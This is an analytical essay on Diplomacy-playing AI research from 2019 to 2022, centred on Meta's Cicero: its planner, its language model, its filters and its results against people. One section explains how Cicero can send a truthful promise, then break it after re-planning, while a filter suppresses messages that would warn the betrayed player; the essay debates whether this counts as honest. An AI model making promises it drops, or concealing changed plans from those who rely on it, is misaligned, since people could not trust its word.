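Like Brown, one commenter who claimed to work in the area described their expectations only after the announcement, saying they had thought human-level play with conversation was still a few years off. In the discussion of *On the Diplomacy AI*, a post about the result, another commenter called the news "the most depressing thing" they had seen in AI, perhaps ever. That comment expresses alarm at what the program could do, not necessarily surprise at when it arrived. Comments like these can't establish how surprised informed people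 were, or how common the surprise was.

In small steps, retelling turned a recollection and an aside into two competing dated forecasts, making the record look firmer than it is. In the news story, Brown thought success would take "a decade." In Branwen's comments, this became "at least a decade," attributed to the researchers, and then a 2029 date attributed to both authors and forecasters. Branwen's own remark that natural-language agents couldn't be much more difficult became a prediction that they would arrive soon.

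The forecasts that are easy to find are also a biased sample. Branwen's line from 2020 is easy to find because he drew attention to it when Cicero appeared. Someone who predicted in the same month that the full game would take until 2040, or that a program would master it by the end of the year, would have had no reason to bring it up again. The fairest way to recover the missing forecasts would be to search posts, papers and interviews from 2019 to 2022 for any mention of the full game, and count the wrong and vague statements along with the good ones. Even then, the sample would come from the few people who cared enough about Diplomacy to write about it, many of whom were building programs to play it.

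## Experiments on the game without conversation, 2019 to 2022

Few people recorded forecasts for full-press Diplomacy, but forecasters could follow a series of experiments on the no-press game. Leaving out conversation let researchers work first on choosing moves, which was already difficult. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with 15 units can choose from about $26^{15}$, or $1.7 \times 10^{21}$, combinations. No program can check them all, and until 2019 the best programs relied on hand-written rules.

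### Imitating people

In September 2019, Philip Paquette and colleagues at the University of Montreal and the University of Michigan introduced DipNet in *No Press Diplomacy*. They collected 156,468 human games, most of them full-press, although the records did not include the messages. They trained DipNet on recorded games to predict what the human players did, a method called behavioral cloning. DipNet takes in the board and the previous turn's orders, then writes orders for one unit at a time so that later orders can fit earlier ones. It matched a human player's complete set of orders for a turn 23.5% of the time.

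DipNet's test opponents were all other programs. The strongest, Albert, used hand-written rules. One DipNet playing six copies of Albert won 28.9% of 208 games outright, while one Albert playing six DipNets won 5.8% of 278. If the two had been equally strong, the lone program would have won at most 14.3% of games. Learning only by imitating human players had therefore produced a stronger program than decades of work on hand-written rules.

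The team also trained DipNet further by self-play, which made it somewhat better at winning but worse at cooperating. They measured cooperation by counting how often players supported another player's unit, and how often the attack or defense would have failed without that support.

| Players | Share of supports given to another player's unit | Share of those that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% |
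| People, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, DipNet offered support more often, but the share of that support that made a difference fell by about half. This was an early sign that self-play could damage the habits a program had learned from people.

Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind had more success in June 2020. Their program uses one network to sample several sets of orders for itself and several likely sets for the other six players. A second network estimates the value of each resulting position, and the program chooses the orders with the best average value. The researchers trained a new network to imitate these choices, then repeated the process. They trained some versions of the program against a mixture of earlier versions, because the best reply to one opponent can be a poor reply to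 another.

A single copy of each of the three main versions scored between 19.4% and 26.4% against six original DipNets. A single DipNet scored only 0.8% against six copies of the strongest version. The scoring split the points equally among survivors when a game ran out of time, so these figures are not comparable with sum-of-squares scores. The programs also had weaknesses, and the best opponent designed to exploit them scored 48%.

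Anthony and colleagues wrote that existing no-press programs were "far weaker than human players" and listed human-level no-press play as an open question. When Branwen linked to this paper and predicted that adding conversation would be an easy next step, no one had convincingly reached human level in the no-press game.

### Adding search, and playing against people

That first step came four months later, in October 2020, when Gray and colleagues at Facebook AI Research (later Meta AI) reported on SearchBot, which combined imitation with planning. They first trained a model to imitate the moves of players with above-average ratings in 46,148 games from webDiplomacy. On each turn, SearchBot takes the sets of orders this model predicts are most likely for each player, usually five sets for every unit the player has. It simulates combinations of these sets, uses the imitation model to play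 on for two or three turns, and estimates the final scores.

SearchBot repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. After each round, it shifts every player's choices toward the orders that would have served that player better. It then plays its own part of the resulting plan. This took between 2 and 20 minutes per turn. The method was not guaranteed to find good moves with seven players, but it raised the new imitation model's score against six DipNets from 20.2% to 51.1%.

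The team then entered SearchBot anonymously in no-press games on webDiplomacy. Its average score over 116 games was 26.6%, and its rating placed it 17th among the site's 901 no-press players. The average is almost four standard errors above the 14.3% baseline, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Most of these games split draws equally, although the researchers had trained SearchBot to maximize its sum-of-squares score. Under sum-of-squares scoring, its average rises to 30.9%.

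A program with a good average could still have a weakness that people would learn to exploit. To test for this, the researchers invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to play repeatedly against six copies of the same program. In 35 games against each program, the two experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the new imitation model and 5.7% against SearchBot.

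This is strong evidence that search removed the easy exploits, but the 5.7% figure probably exaggerates SearchBot's advantage in skill. Six copies of one program play alike and can coordinate without talking, which leaves the human an outsider. But the six copies of DipNet also played alike, and the experts beat them easily.

### Self-play without human games

SearchBot relied on human games to list plausible moves and to predict what other players would do. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) removed the human data. Their program, DORA, started with random networks and learned by playing against itself. It also had to find good moves that its networks would never suggest. In one position from the paper, France looks strong, but Austria has exactly two sets of orders that dislodge a unit in Tyrolia. A random guess would find one of them about once in a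 million tries. DORA searched more efficiently by taking promising plans, changing the orders of units close to one another, and keeping the changes that helped.

The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player variant, in which France and Austria play on the usual map. They invited top players of this variant and allowed them unlimited practice games. DORA won all 13 of its official games as Austria and averaged 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction to reduce the effect of luck.

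Bakhtin and colleagues called DORA's play superhuman, and its 26 games against top players are reasonable support for the claim. But a program they trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it in at least 85% of their games.

In the seven-player game, DORA's success depended on which programs it played against. The researchers compared it with SearchBot and with a program trained first on human games and then by self-play. Each row of the table gives one program's average score when it played alone against six copies of another.

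| Single program | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% to 7.5% (separate training run) | 2.2% |
| Human-started program | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone SearchBot scored almost nothing against six DORAs, so DORA was not simply weaker than SearchBot. Even two DORAs that differed only in their random starting points did badly when playing with each other. This is the problem of Kiel and Munich on a much larger scale. The human-started program did far better among SearchBots. It worked best when the researchers kept self-play from erasing the human habits, by stopping training early and never updating the network that proposed moves in its practice games.

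None of these seven-player games included people, so the 2021 claim that DORA would do poorly among humans was an inference from its results against programs, most of which had learned from human games. The researchers tested the claim directly a year later with a retrained DORA, which played 50 games, each against six people. It averaged 13%, with a standard error of 3 points, and ranked 32nd of 43 players. That average is close to the 14.3% baseline, so DORA was roughly an average player in that group, a poor result for a method that had beaten top players in the two-player variant.

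Clashing conventions explain some of this result, but probably not all of it. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed DORA's games without knowing which program they were watching. One noted that when DORA played Turkey, it played as if Russia would not attack, even after Russia had done so repeatedly, and that it didn't allow for human vindictiveness. Another thought it made enemies by attacking too many players at once. But the experts also saw tactical blunders unrelated to cooperation. DORA had trained only against copies of itself, so it may rarely have encountered the kinds of positions that arise in games with people.

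### Diplodocus

The 50 games were part of a tournament for a new program, Diplodocus. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, which still learned through self-play but was kept closer to human behavior. It used a version of piKL, a planning method that penalizes a plan for departing from a human-imitating policy, called the anchor policy. During planning, Diplodocus modeled some players as staying very close to the anchor policy and others as straying further to score better. Its own penalty was among the weakest, so it could predict human-like behavior from others without having to copy human mistakes.

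The researchers tested two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, which differed in the penalties they used in training. They also entered DORA and BRBot, a program trained to find the best reply to the imitation model. Each program played 50 games, always against six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They had five minutes per turn and knew that each game contained a program, but not which player it was. The organizers paid them by the hour, so nobody could earn more by colluding.

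The researchers used Elo, a rating that accounts for the strength of opponents, to rank everyone who played at least five games. They adapted it for seven-player games and corrected for the countries each player drew. The table shows the top six and DORA.

| Player | Elo rank | Average score ± standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Human | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
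| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Human | 4 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| Human | 5 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

First place doesn't establish that Diplodocus was better than the best human players. Diplodocus-High led the top-ranked person by two percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about seven points. Two people who played too few games to qualify had higher averages, one with 35% over two games and the other 29% in one game. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Bakhtin and colleagues claimed only that Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in this group.

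The comparison with DORA is more convincing. The two programs used the same network design and learned in largely similar ways, but Diplodocus-High scored 14 points higher, a difference of almost three standard errors. BRBot also did well, so the tournament gives much better evidence for using human data than for the particular way Diplodocus used it.

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, so expert opinion on a few games is a rough measure of strength. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a professional player named Zijlstra recalls playing Austria in a game where Diplodocus, as Italy, entered one of his home centers early on. People often treat this as an act of war in no-press games, but Diplodocus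 finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra says Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling" of the silent game. A Markus Zijlstra is among Cicero's authors, so this may not be an independent opinion.

### Agreements between programs

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind gave programs a fixed way to agree on contracts about their joint plans without using ordinary language. Programs that could make these agreements outperformed those that could not, but a program that broke its agreements could exploit others that kept theirs.

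The researchers then made the other programs inclined to punish anyone who broke a contract. This sharply reduced the advantage of cheating, and most communication stayed truthful. A threat to retaliate can make non-binding promises believable. Suppose England gains one center by breaking its word to France. England comes out ahead if France ignores the betrayal, but if France spends the next few turns attacking and England loses two centers as a result, England would have done better to keep its promise.

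*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) presented this work as a way to study communication and cooperation in a closed setting. The work shows that programs can deal with broken promises without understanding English, but not that they could handle human promises, which may be vague, conditional or ambiguous. People may also forgive a betrayal, or punish what was only a misunderstanding. DeepMind published the work on December 6, 2022, two weeks after Meta announced Cicero, so it could not have informed forecasts made before that announcement.

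### What silence left out

In the human games that Paquette's team collected, players supported one another's units about equally often with and without private messages, but the support was effective three times as often when they could talk. The two sets of games may have attracted different players, so conversation may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the figures suggest that a no-press program faces opponents who have trouble working together. A program that wins by tactics would face a much better organized defense in full-press games.

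One expert who reviewed Diplodocus made a similar point about Diplodocus-High, which the expert thought gave little weight to cooperation and kept fighting when attacked. Many great no-press players do the same, the expert wrote, but "it will not hold up in press games." In press games, allies can ask about motives that a silent player could leave unclear.

The no-press experiments also never tested whether a program could write a message that matched its orders, notice that a neighbor was lying, or persuade another player to change plans. In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues still described communicating intentionally with people as "a major challenge" for AI.

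The experiments provided indirect evidence about language, because a language is a set of conventions. DORA's failure suggested that a program could not learn to negotiate with people by inventing its own conventions. Diplodocus's results suggested that a program could instead learn conventions from human records and let planning improve on them only within limits. The same approach might work for conversation, but nobody knew whether it would, and English has vastly more conventions than the support orders in a silent game.

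### What a forecaster could have known

| Date | Best published evidence on no-press play | Tests against people |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Imitation beat hand-written programs | None reported for DipNet |
| End of 2020 | Imitation with search reached the top 2% of a website's players | 116 anonymous games |
| End of 2021 | Self-play from scratch was superhuman with two players, but clashed with human-like programs in the full-size game | 26 two-player games |
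| October 2022 | Self-play tied to human behavior ranked first and third in a mixed field | 200 games with six people each |

The largest change in the outlook for full-press play came in 2020. At the end of 2019, a forecaster had to allow for failure both on the board and in conversation. Suppose the forecaster gave a 50% chance that a program would match strong no-press players by 2025, and a 20% chance that, if one did, a program would also master conversation by then. The chance of success at the full game would be 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. SearchBot removed most of the doubt about play on the board, which would have raised the forecast to about 20% without any news about language. Further progress on the board could add little after that, because nearly all the remaining doubt concerned conversation.

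Bachrach and Kokotajlo both gave their views after SearchBot, when conversation was the main remaining obstacle. Kokotajlo expected games against people to help counter private conventions, and DORA's results two months later showed that such conventions were a real problem. Diplodocus then dealt with the problem by using recorded human games, which cost much less than arranging live ones. A forecaster in October 2022 therefore had some reason to choose an earlier date than Kokotajlo's 2025.

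The papers also contained clues about who was working toward full-press play. Gray and colleagues ended theirs by asking whether similar search could work in variants that let players coordinate. The Diplodocus paper, published the month before Cicero's announcement, suggested extending its methods to dialogue. A careful reader could have noticed that a well-funded team had published on Diplomacy three Octobers in a row and was now writing about conversation. But without a published score from a full-press game against people, that reader could not have told whether the team was months or years from success.

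## How Cicero links conversation to moves, and what tests of its parts showed

Cicero extended Diplodocus's combination of human records and planning to games with conversation. It consists of many separate models, but its two main parts are a planner that predicts and chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. The planner picks a set of orders for Cicero and for the person it is writing to, and the language model writes a message to fit those orders. Bakhtin and colleagues call this set of orders an intent.

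### One turn from start to finish

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the process with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England and has just proposed a truce that would benefit both. Cicero goes through the same steps each time it sends or receives a message.

Cicero first uses a model trained on human games to predict what each player will do. From the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations, the model gives a probability for each likely set of orders. The planner shifts these probabilities toward moves that would serve each player well, then chooses Cicero's best orders in response. In one example, Cicero is playing France. If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for a French withdrawal, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will go and plans to pull back its own fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France after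 fighting all game, Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90% and plans to attack Edinburgh. If England will leave only if France also moves out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero plans to withdraw its fleet but keep its armies on the coast, because the planner calculates that moving them out would make France too vulnerable.

Cicero then chooses an intent for the message, which combines the plan it has just computed for itself with orders for the recipient. To choose the recipient's orders, it looks for ones that the recipient is reasonably likely to play and that people would plausibly discuss at that point in the conversation, then picks those that would help Cicero most. A message can therefore suggest a move that the recipient had not planned, but rarely one that would be absurd for them.

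The language model writes several candidate messages to match the intent. Filters discard candidates that look nonsensical, contradict the plan or seem likely to hurt Cicero's prospects, and Cicero sends one of those that remain. The process starts again when Cicero next sends or receives a message. When the negotiation period ends, Cicero submits the last orders it computed.

A separate model determines whether Cicero writes to each player. It learned this from human games, but the top 5% of players send almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added rules to make Cicero send more messages. In the first two game years, it tries to write to every player each turn. Later, it also writes to a player whenever it plans to support them, receive their support or attack a common enemy with them.

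Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, and blitz games left little time for that. The team gave each of the six conversations its own computer and used another to keep the orders up to date. A new message from Austria did not interrupt a reply to Italy, because constant interruptions could have kept Cicero from ever finishing a message. As a result, a message could be slightly out of date if other players had just written.

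### Teaching a language model to follow a plan

The training data came from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with about 12.9 million messages in total. The researchers took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), already trained on internet text, and trained it further to predict each Diplomacy message from the board, the recent orders and the sender's earlier conversations. They also gave the model a rating of the sender's strength from 1 to 5. During Cicero's games they always set this rating to 5, so that the model would imitate roughly the best fifth of players.

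Imitation alone would produce messages that sounded right but had no connection to Cicero's plan. To connect the two, the researchers needed an intent for every training message, but nobody had recorded what the senders intended. They could have used the orders the two players later submitted, but those orders don't match the message if the sender lied or a later message changed the plan.

Labeling lies in this way could also have taught the model to lie. If England promised to leave Belgium alone and then attacked it, the label would pair the attack with the promise. After training on many such pairs, the model might write false reassurances whenever Cicero's plan was hostile.

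The researchers instead trained another model to work out which orders a conversation pointed to. They trained it on a "truthful" subset of the games, which left out the 5% of turns in which a player seemed most likely to have lied. They found these turns by estimating how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn." When the model labeled a message, it saw the conversation only up to that point. The researchers also added an invented line from each player confirming that they had entered the orders, which made the model treat the proposal as agreed.

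Cicero's developers tested the labels on 194 messages that they had matched with orders by hand. For example, the right label for a request to move Munich to Burgundy includes that order. The simplest version of the labeling model included the right orders for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversation raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements to the training data raised it to 93%, and removing likely lies from that data raised it to 97%. The last change corrected about eight labels, fewer than either of the others.

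### Predicting people without believing every message

The planner starts from the anchor policy, an imitation model that other players can mislead with false messages. In one test, the imitation model was playing England and gave a 94% chance to convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned to associate the thanks with the move. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes how a player could similarly use messages to get an imitation program to move a unit out of Paris.

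Cicero deals with this through piKL, the planning method that Diplodocus had also used. To predict what player $i$ will do, piKL looks for the policy $\pi_i$ that maximizes

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\|\tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected final score, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies and $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy. The last term measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor:

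$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\tau)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

This distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are the same. It grows as $\pi$ gives more weight to actions that are unlikely under $\tau$. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from the anchor.

If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy under this rule gives each action $a$ a probability proportional to

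$$\tau(a)\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected score from that action. But when one player's policy changes, the value of everyone else's actions changes too. piKL therefore repeats the calculation for each player and averages the result with the earlier rounds. Cicero ran 256 rounds for each opponent.

Take an invented case in which England has promised France to leave the Channel. Judging by the conversation, the anchor policy gives England a 0.8 probability of keeping the promise and 0.2 of breaking it. England's expected final score is 0.10 if it keeps the promise and 0.13 if it breaks it. With $\lambda=0.1$, piKL puts the chance that England keeps its promise at

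$$\frac{0.8e^{0.10/0.1}}{0.8e^{0.10/0.1}+0.2e^{0.13/0.1}}=\frac{2.17}{2.17+0.73}\approx 75\%$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the same calculation gives a 17% chance of keeping the promise. The conversation still points to keeping it, but the extra score from breaking it now counts for much more. The chance isn't zero because of the penalty for departing from the anchor. After that penalty, keeping the promise 17% of the time and breaking it 83% of the time is worth 0.1157 to England, compared with 0.1139 for always breaking it and 0.1060 for following the anchor exactly.

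Like Diplodocus, Cicero used a range of penalties. It gave equal probability to six values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.3, and adjusted them for how uncertain the position was. Without that adjustment, averaging over all six values gives England a 38% chance of keeping its promise in the invented case. Cicero predicted that a player would break a promise when the player stood to gain enough from it, and made no separate judgment about whether a message was a lie.

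Some evidence suggests that this describes people better than pure imitation does. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested a related method in chess. A program that imitated players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted their moves 53.2% of the time. Adding a short search that stayed close to the imitation model raised this to 54.3%, and most of the search settings they tried also made the program stronger. The gain in accuracy is small but plausible, since people also plan ahead. In no-press Diplomacy, they found that piKL predicted human moves about as well as imitation and played much better.

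Private conversations complicate the planning. If Cicero, as Italy, discusses a move into Venice with Austria, France should not be able to react to it. Cicero therefore runs piKL separately with each opponent, using only the conversation between the two of them. A model that needs less compute and ignores conversation fills in plausible moves for the other five players. Cicero then samples 1,000 combinations of the opponents' moves and gives more weight to combinations whose moves fit together, since the opponents may have made agreements in private.

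The model that estimates final scores also had to account for private agreements. It learned by self-play, with a version of piKL keeping its play close to that of humans. Simulating conversations as well would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so the researchers relied on patterns in the human records, where players who had talked made moves that fit together. Against six imitation programs that coordinated their moves, a program using the new value model averaged 55%, compared with 47% using one trained by the earlier method for no-press games. Against programs that acted independently, it averaged 22% with the new model and 26% with the older one. This pattern would be expected if the new model had learned to anticipate coordination.

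### How a truthful message can lead to a broken promise

Cicero uses a different rule for its own orders. Once it has predicted the other players' moves, it chooses the single action $a$ with the highest value of

$$u(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a), \qquad \lambda=0.003$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term penalizes actions that seem unlikely given the conversation. The penalty is small because $\lambda$ is small. The researchers wanted Cicero to be free to depart from what a person would probably do when the person's choice would be a mistake.

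Suppose Cicero is the player considering a promise to stay out of the Channel, and its anchor policy again gives a probability of 0.8 to staying out and 0.2 to moving in. When Cicero writes to England, staying out is worth slightly more than moving in. Two minutes later, Germany offers help that makes moving in more attractive.

| Action | Expected score when Cicero writes | After the penalty | Expected score after Germany's offer | After the penalty |
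|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.12 | 0.1193 | 0.10 | 0.0993 |
| Break it | 0.11 | 0.1052 | 0.13 | 0.1252 |

When Cicero makes the promise, it plans to stay out, so the message is truthful. After Germany's offer, it plans to move in, and it submits that order if nothing else changes. With these anchor probabilities, Cicero breaks the promise whenever doing so gains more than $0.003\log 4$, or about 0.004, which is less than half a percentage point of the final score. To prevent a betrayal that gains 0.03, the anchor policy would have to assign keeping the promise about 22,000 times the probability of breaking it.

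Cicero has no rule requiring it to tell England that the plan has changed. It might send England another message, using the hostile plan as the new intent. But one of its filters removes messages that would help the recipient defend against the plan, so it would probably remove a frank warning.

The Cicero team defended this behavior in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in December 2022. One member, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that the program sometimes failed to follow through because it might "change its mind," but did not lie to mislead. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, added that its messages had matched its plans when it sent them. The forum post *we need to talk about cicero* objects that a match lasting only until the next calculation is hardly consistency. The objection is fair if honesty means that other people can rely on a promise, because Cicero's design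 links its messages to its plans only at the moment of sending, and England needs to know what Cicero's final orders will be. Later studies examined how often Cicero misled people in practice.

### The message filters

The language model made many mistakes even when it had a good plan. It contradicted itself, described moves that never happened and miscounted units by one or two. To catch such errors, the researchers trained 16 classifiers, models that separate sensible messages from nonsensical ones. They created examples of nonsense by swapping place names, changing numbers, removing parts of the earlier conversation and having weaker models fill in missing words.

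A second filter estimated whether a message would make Cicero's planned orders look less likely to a reader, a sign that the message contradicts the plan. A third compared the strategic value of eight candidate messages by predicting how the recipient would respond to each and how well Cicero's plan would then do. If the candidates differed enough, it removed the worst three.

| Filter | Test sample | Result |
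|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 362 messages, 96 of them nonsensical | Caught 83% of the nonsense |
| Contradicts the plan | 1,013 messages, 20 of them contradictory | Caught 65% of the contradictions and rejected 24% of the other messages |
| Poor strategy | 127 situations | Experts preferred the accepted message in 62% of the pairs where they had a preference |

The first two filters discarded many good messages along with the bad. On the 1,448 messages that the researchers used to tune the nonsense filter, it caught 90% of the 348 nonsensical ones but rejected 63% of all the messages, including more than half of the sensible ones. This reduced the share of nonsense from 24% of the messages the language model wrote to about 6% of those that passed the filter. In Cicero's games against people, the filter rejected 53% of the candidate messages.

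The second filter's result rests on very few cases, because it caught 13 of only 20 contradictions (65%). The researchers also set the filter's threshold on the same sample, which probably makes the result look better than it would on new messages. For every contradiction it caught, the filter rejected about 18 messages that did not contradict the plan. An expert who reviewed five games still thought the conversation improved, because many of the harmless messages the filter removed were "generic waffle." The strategy filter's 62% is better than chance, but experts preferred the rejected message in more than a third of the pairs where they had a preference.

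Simpler rules removed repeated messages, insults, and remarks about subjects Cicero had no information on, such as earlier games or a player's time zone. Another rule blocked some very short messages, because one dull reply tended to lead to more dull replies.

### Did intents and conversation help?

The researchers compared three versions of the language model in 126 situations from human games to find out what the intents added. The first version received only the conversation, the second also received the board and recent orders, and the third, which Cicero used, received all of these and an intent. Two Diplomacy experts rated the unfiltered messages.

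| What the model received | Fits the board | Fits Cicero's plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Information about the board did the most to prevent false statements about it. Adding intents left only four more of the 126 messages free of such errors, but 12 more fit the plan and 10 more were of high quality. Both experts were co-authors of the study and had chosen the situations for being interesting, though they didn't know which version had produced which message. The results are good evidence that intents kept messages in line with the plan, but they don't show that such messages persuade people, because nobody had to act on them.

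Cicero's games against people give a more direct sign that conversation affected its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues counted the supports between Cicero and other players in which the supported unit made the expected move. Cicero's final orders produced 2.6 per game. The orders it had planned before each turn's conversation would have produced 2.1, and orders from the no-press program Diplodocus-High would have produced 1.6. The human players in those games averaged 3.5. Conversation therefore helped Cicero coordinate with people, but Cicero was still clearly worse at this than they were.

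The researchers also removed parts of Cicero and had each reduced version play 280 simulated games against six copies of another program. The imitation programs in the table chose their moves and messages by copying people, without planning.

| Single program | Score against six imitation programs | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
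| Without the nonsense filter | 35.8% | – |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Value model trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

In the left-hand column, Cicero's score fell by more than half when it sent no messages, but removing the intents and filters did not lower it. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the imitation programs responded to the number of messages. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages usually cooperate, so the imitation programs cooperated with whoever wrote to them most, and Cicero sent more messages without filters. A person would notice if an ally wrote nonsense, so these scores can't show what the intents and filters were worth in games with people.

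The full Ciceros were harder to influence. Sending four times as many messages made almost no difference against six of them. A version that neither sent nor read messages lost about four percentage points, while one with the weaker value model lost about six. Judging positions well therefore mattered more than conversation in this group. But these opponents shared the tested program's habits and weaknesses, and people may be easier or harder to persuade.

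The team did not test a silent Cicero, or one without intents, against people. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official explained that people would probably find such a program frustrating, refuse to cooperate with it and quickly realize it was a machine. Those reasons are sensible, but without such tests nobody can say how much of Cicero's success against people came from conversation.

### How much understanding Cicero needed

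Cicero's language model needed much less than human understanding because the planner did most of the difficult reasoning. The language model only had to turn a list of orders into a suitable message, without having to determine which moves were legal or wise. The imitation models had to estimate which orders a conversation made more likely. Diplomacy suits this division of labor unusually well because players can write much of what they negotiate over as legal orders.

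Three days after the announcement, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, critics of the idea that larger networks alone will lead to human-level AI, similarly observed in Communications of the ACM that Cicero succeeded without directly representing thoughts a human player might have, such as that France expects Belgium to move to Holland, or that a threat would push Germany toward Russia. They also guessed that a modest change to the map or rules would mean retraining Cicero almost from scratch, whereas a person who understood the negotiations could probably adapt.

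However, Cicero had a narrow substitute for this kind of understanding. It predicted what other players would do, accounted for what they could not know, and predicted that they would break promises when doing so helped them. Meta AI argued in its announcement that a program that can't recognize a likely bluff will quickly lose. Cicero could guard against a bluff without modeling the bluffer's state of mind, as long as the bluff concerned the next set of orders. Its language skills were also well below human level. It was poor at explaining the reasons for a complicated plan, and in one test game it suggested that Italy move to Venice and later objected to the same move.

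These facts count against the claim that a program must understand people in a broadly human way to do well at blitz Diplomacy. They give less support to the idea that ordinary progress in language models would have been enough. In the 126 situations, the language model's messages fit the plan less often when it wasn't given an intent, and it relied on 16 classifiers to remove nonsensical messages. The system also needed millions of human messages about this one game. Commentators later disagreed about what this combination implied for AI in general.

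Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that Cicero reasoned about conversation "purely in terms of players' actions for the current turn." It did not model how a message might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game. An intent also included orders for later turns, but Cicero produced these by imitating people, not by using its planner. Intents also gave it little control over when to ask a question, share a secret or explain a decision. The team had considered intents that covered tone or the moves of third parties, but these were harder to label in the training messages and for the planner to choose. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* later described Cicero's messages as transactional compared with the alliance building of top human players.

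This limit affects how Cicero weighs a betrayal. Its value model takes the board and recent orders as input, but not the conversation. After a betrayal, an angry message from England would change Cicero's predictions, just as England's refusal to trust France did in the earlier example. Before the betrayal, Cicero has no estimate of how angry England will be or for how long. It can account for that anger only to the extent that its value model has learned how players tend to respond to similar attacks on the board.

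## Cicero's 40 games against people in 2022

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 full-press games in a blitz league on webDiplomacy, the site whose records had supplied its training data. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it anonymously, against six people in each game. Games ended after 1908 unless someone won outright sooner, and the league scored them by sum of squares. In 72 hours of play, Cicero faced 82 different people and sent them 5,277 messages, about 132 per game or roughly eight in each five-minute negotiation period.

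Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. The team reported this as "more than double" the human average and described Cicero's performance as strong human-level play. The scores show that Cicero was good at this kind of game, but how far the result generalizes depends on who the opponents were, what they knew and how little time they had.

### Scores and ranks

The two averages are really one result, because a score of 25.8% leaves 12.4% for each of the other six players. In general, a player who averages $s$ scores

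$$\frac{6s}{1-s}$$

times as much as the average opponent, and this ratio passes 2 when $s$ passes 25%. Cicero cleared that line by less than one percentage point. Its score was about 1.8 times the 14.3% baseline.

Bakhtin and colleagues gave error bars for Cicero's simulated games but not for its games against people. The Diplodocus tournament offers a rough substitute, because it also pitted one program against six people at five minutes per turn. Diplodocus's average had a standard error of about four percentage points over 50 games. If Cicero's scores varied as much from game to game, its standard error over 40 games would be

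$$4\times\sqrt{\frac{50}{40}}\approx 4.5$$

percentage points. Cicero's average is then about 2.6 standard errors above 14.3%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for its beating an equal share. But a 95% range would run from about 17% to 35%, which means that Cicero's long-run average could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2 times that of its opponents. "More than double" is the middle of a wide range.

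The team also didn't break the results down by country, although some countries are easier to play than others. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which playing France was worth 2.8 more supply centers than playing Russia, the median country. Being assigned easier countries by luck can't explain much of Cicero's score. If it had played France instead of Russia in four more of its 40 games, its average finish would have risen by $4\times 2.8/40$, or 0.28 supply centers. A breakdown would be more useful for checking whether Cicero played any country badly, since 40 games give fewer than six per country on average.

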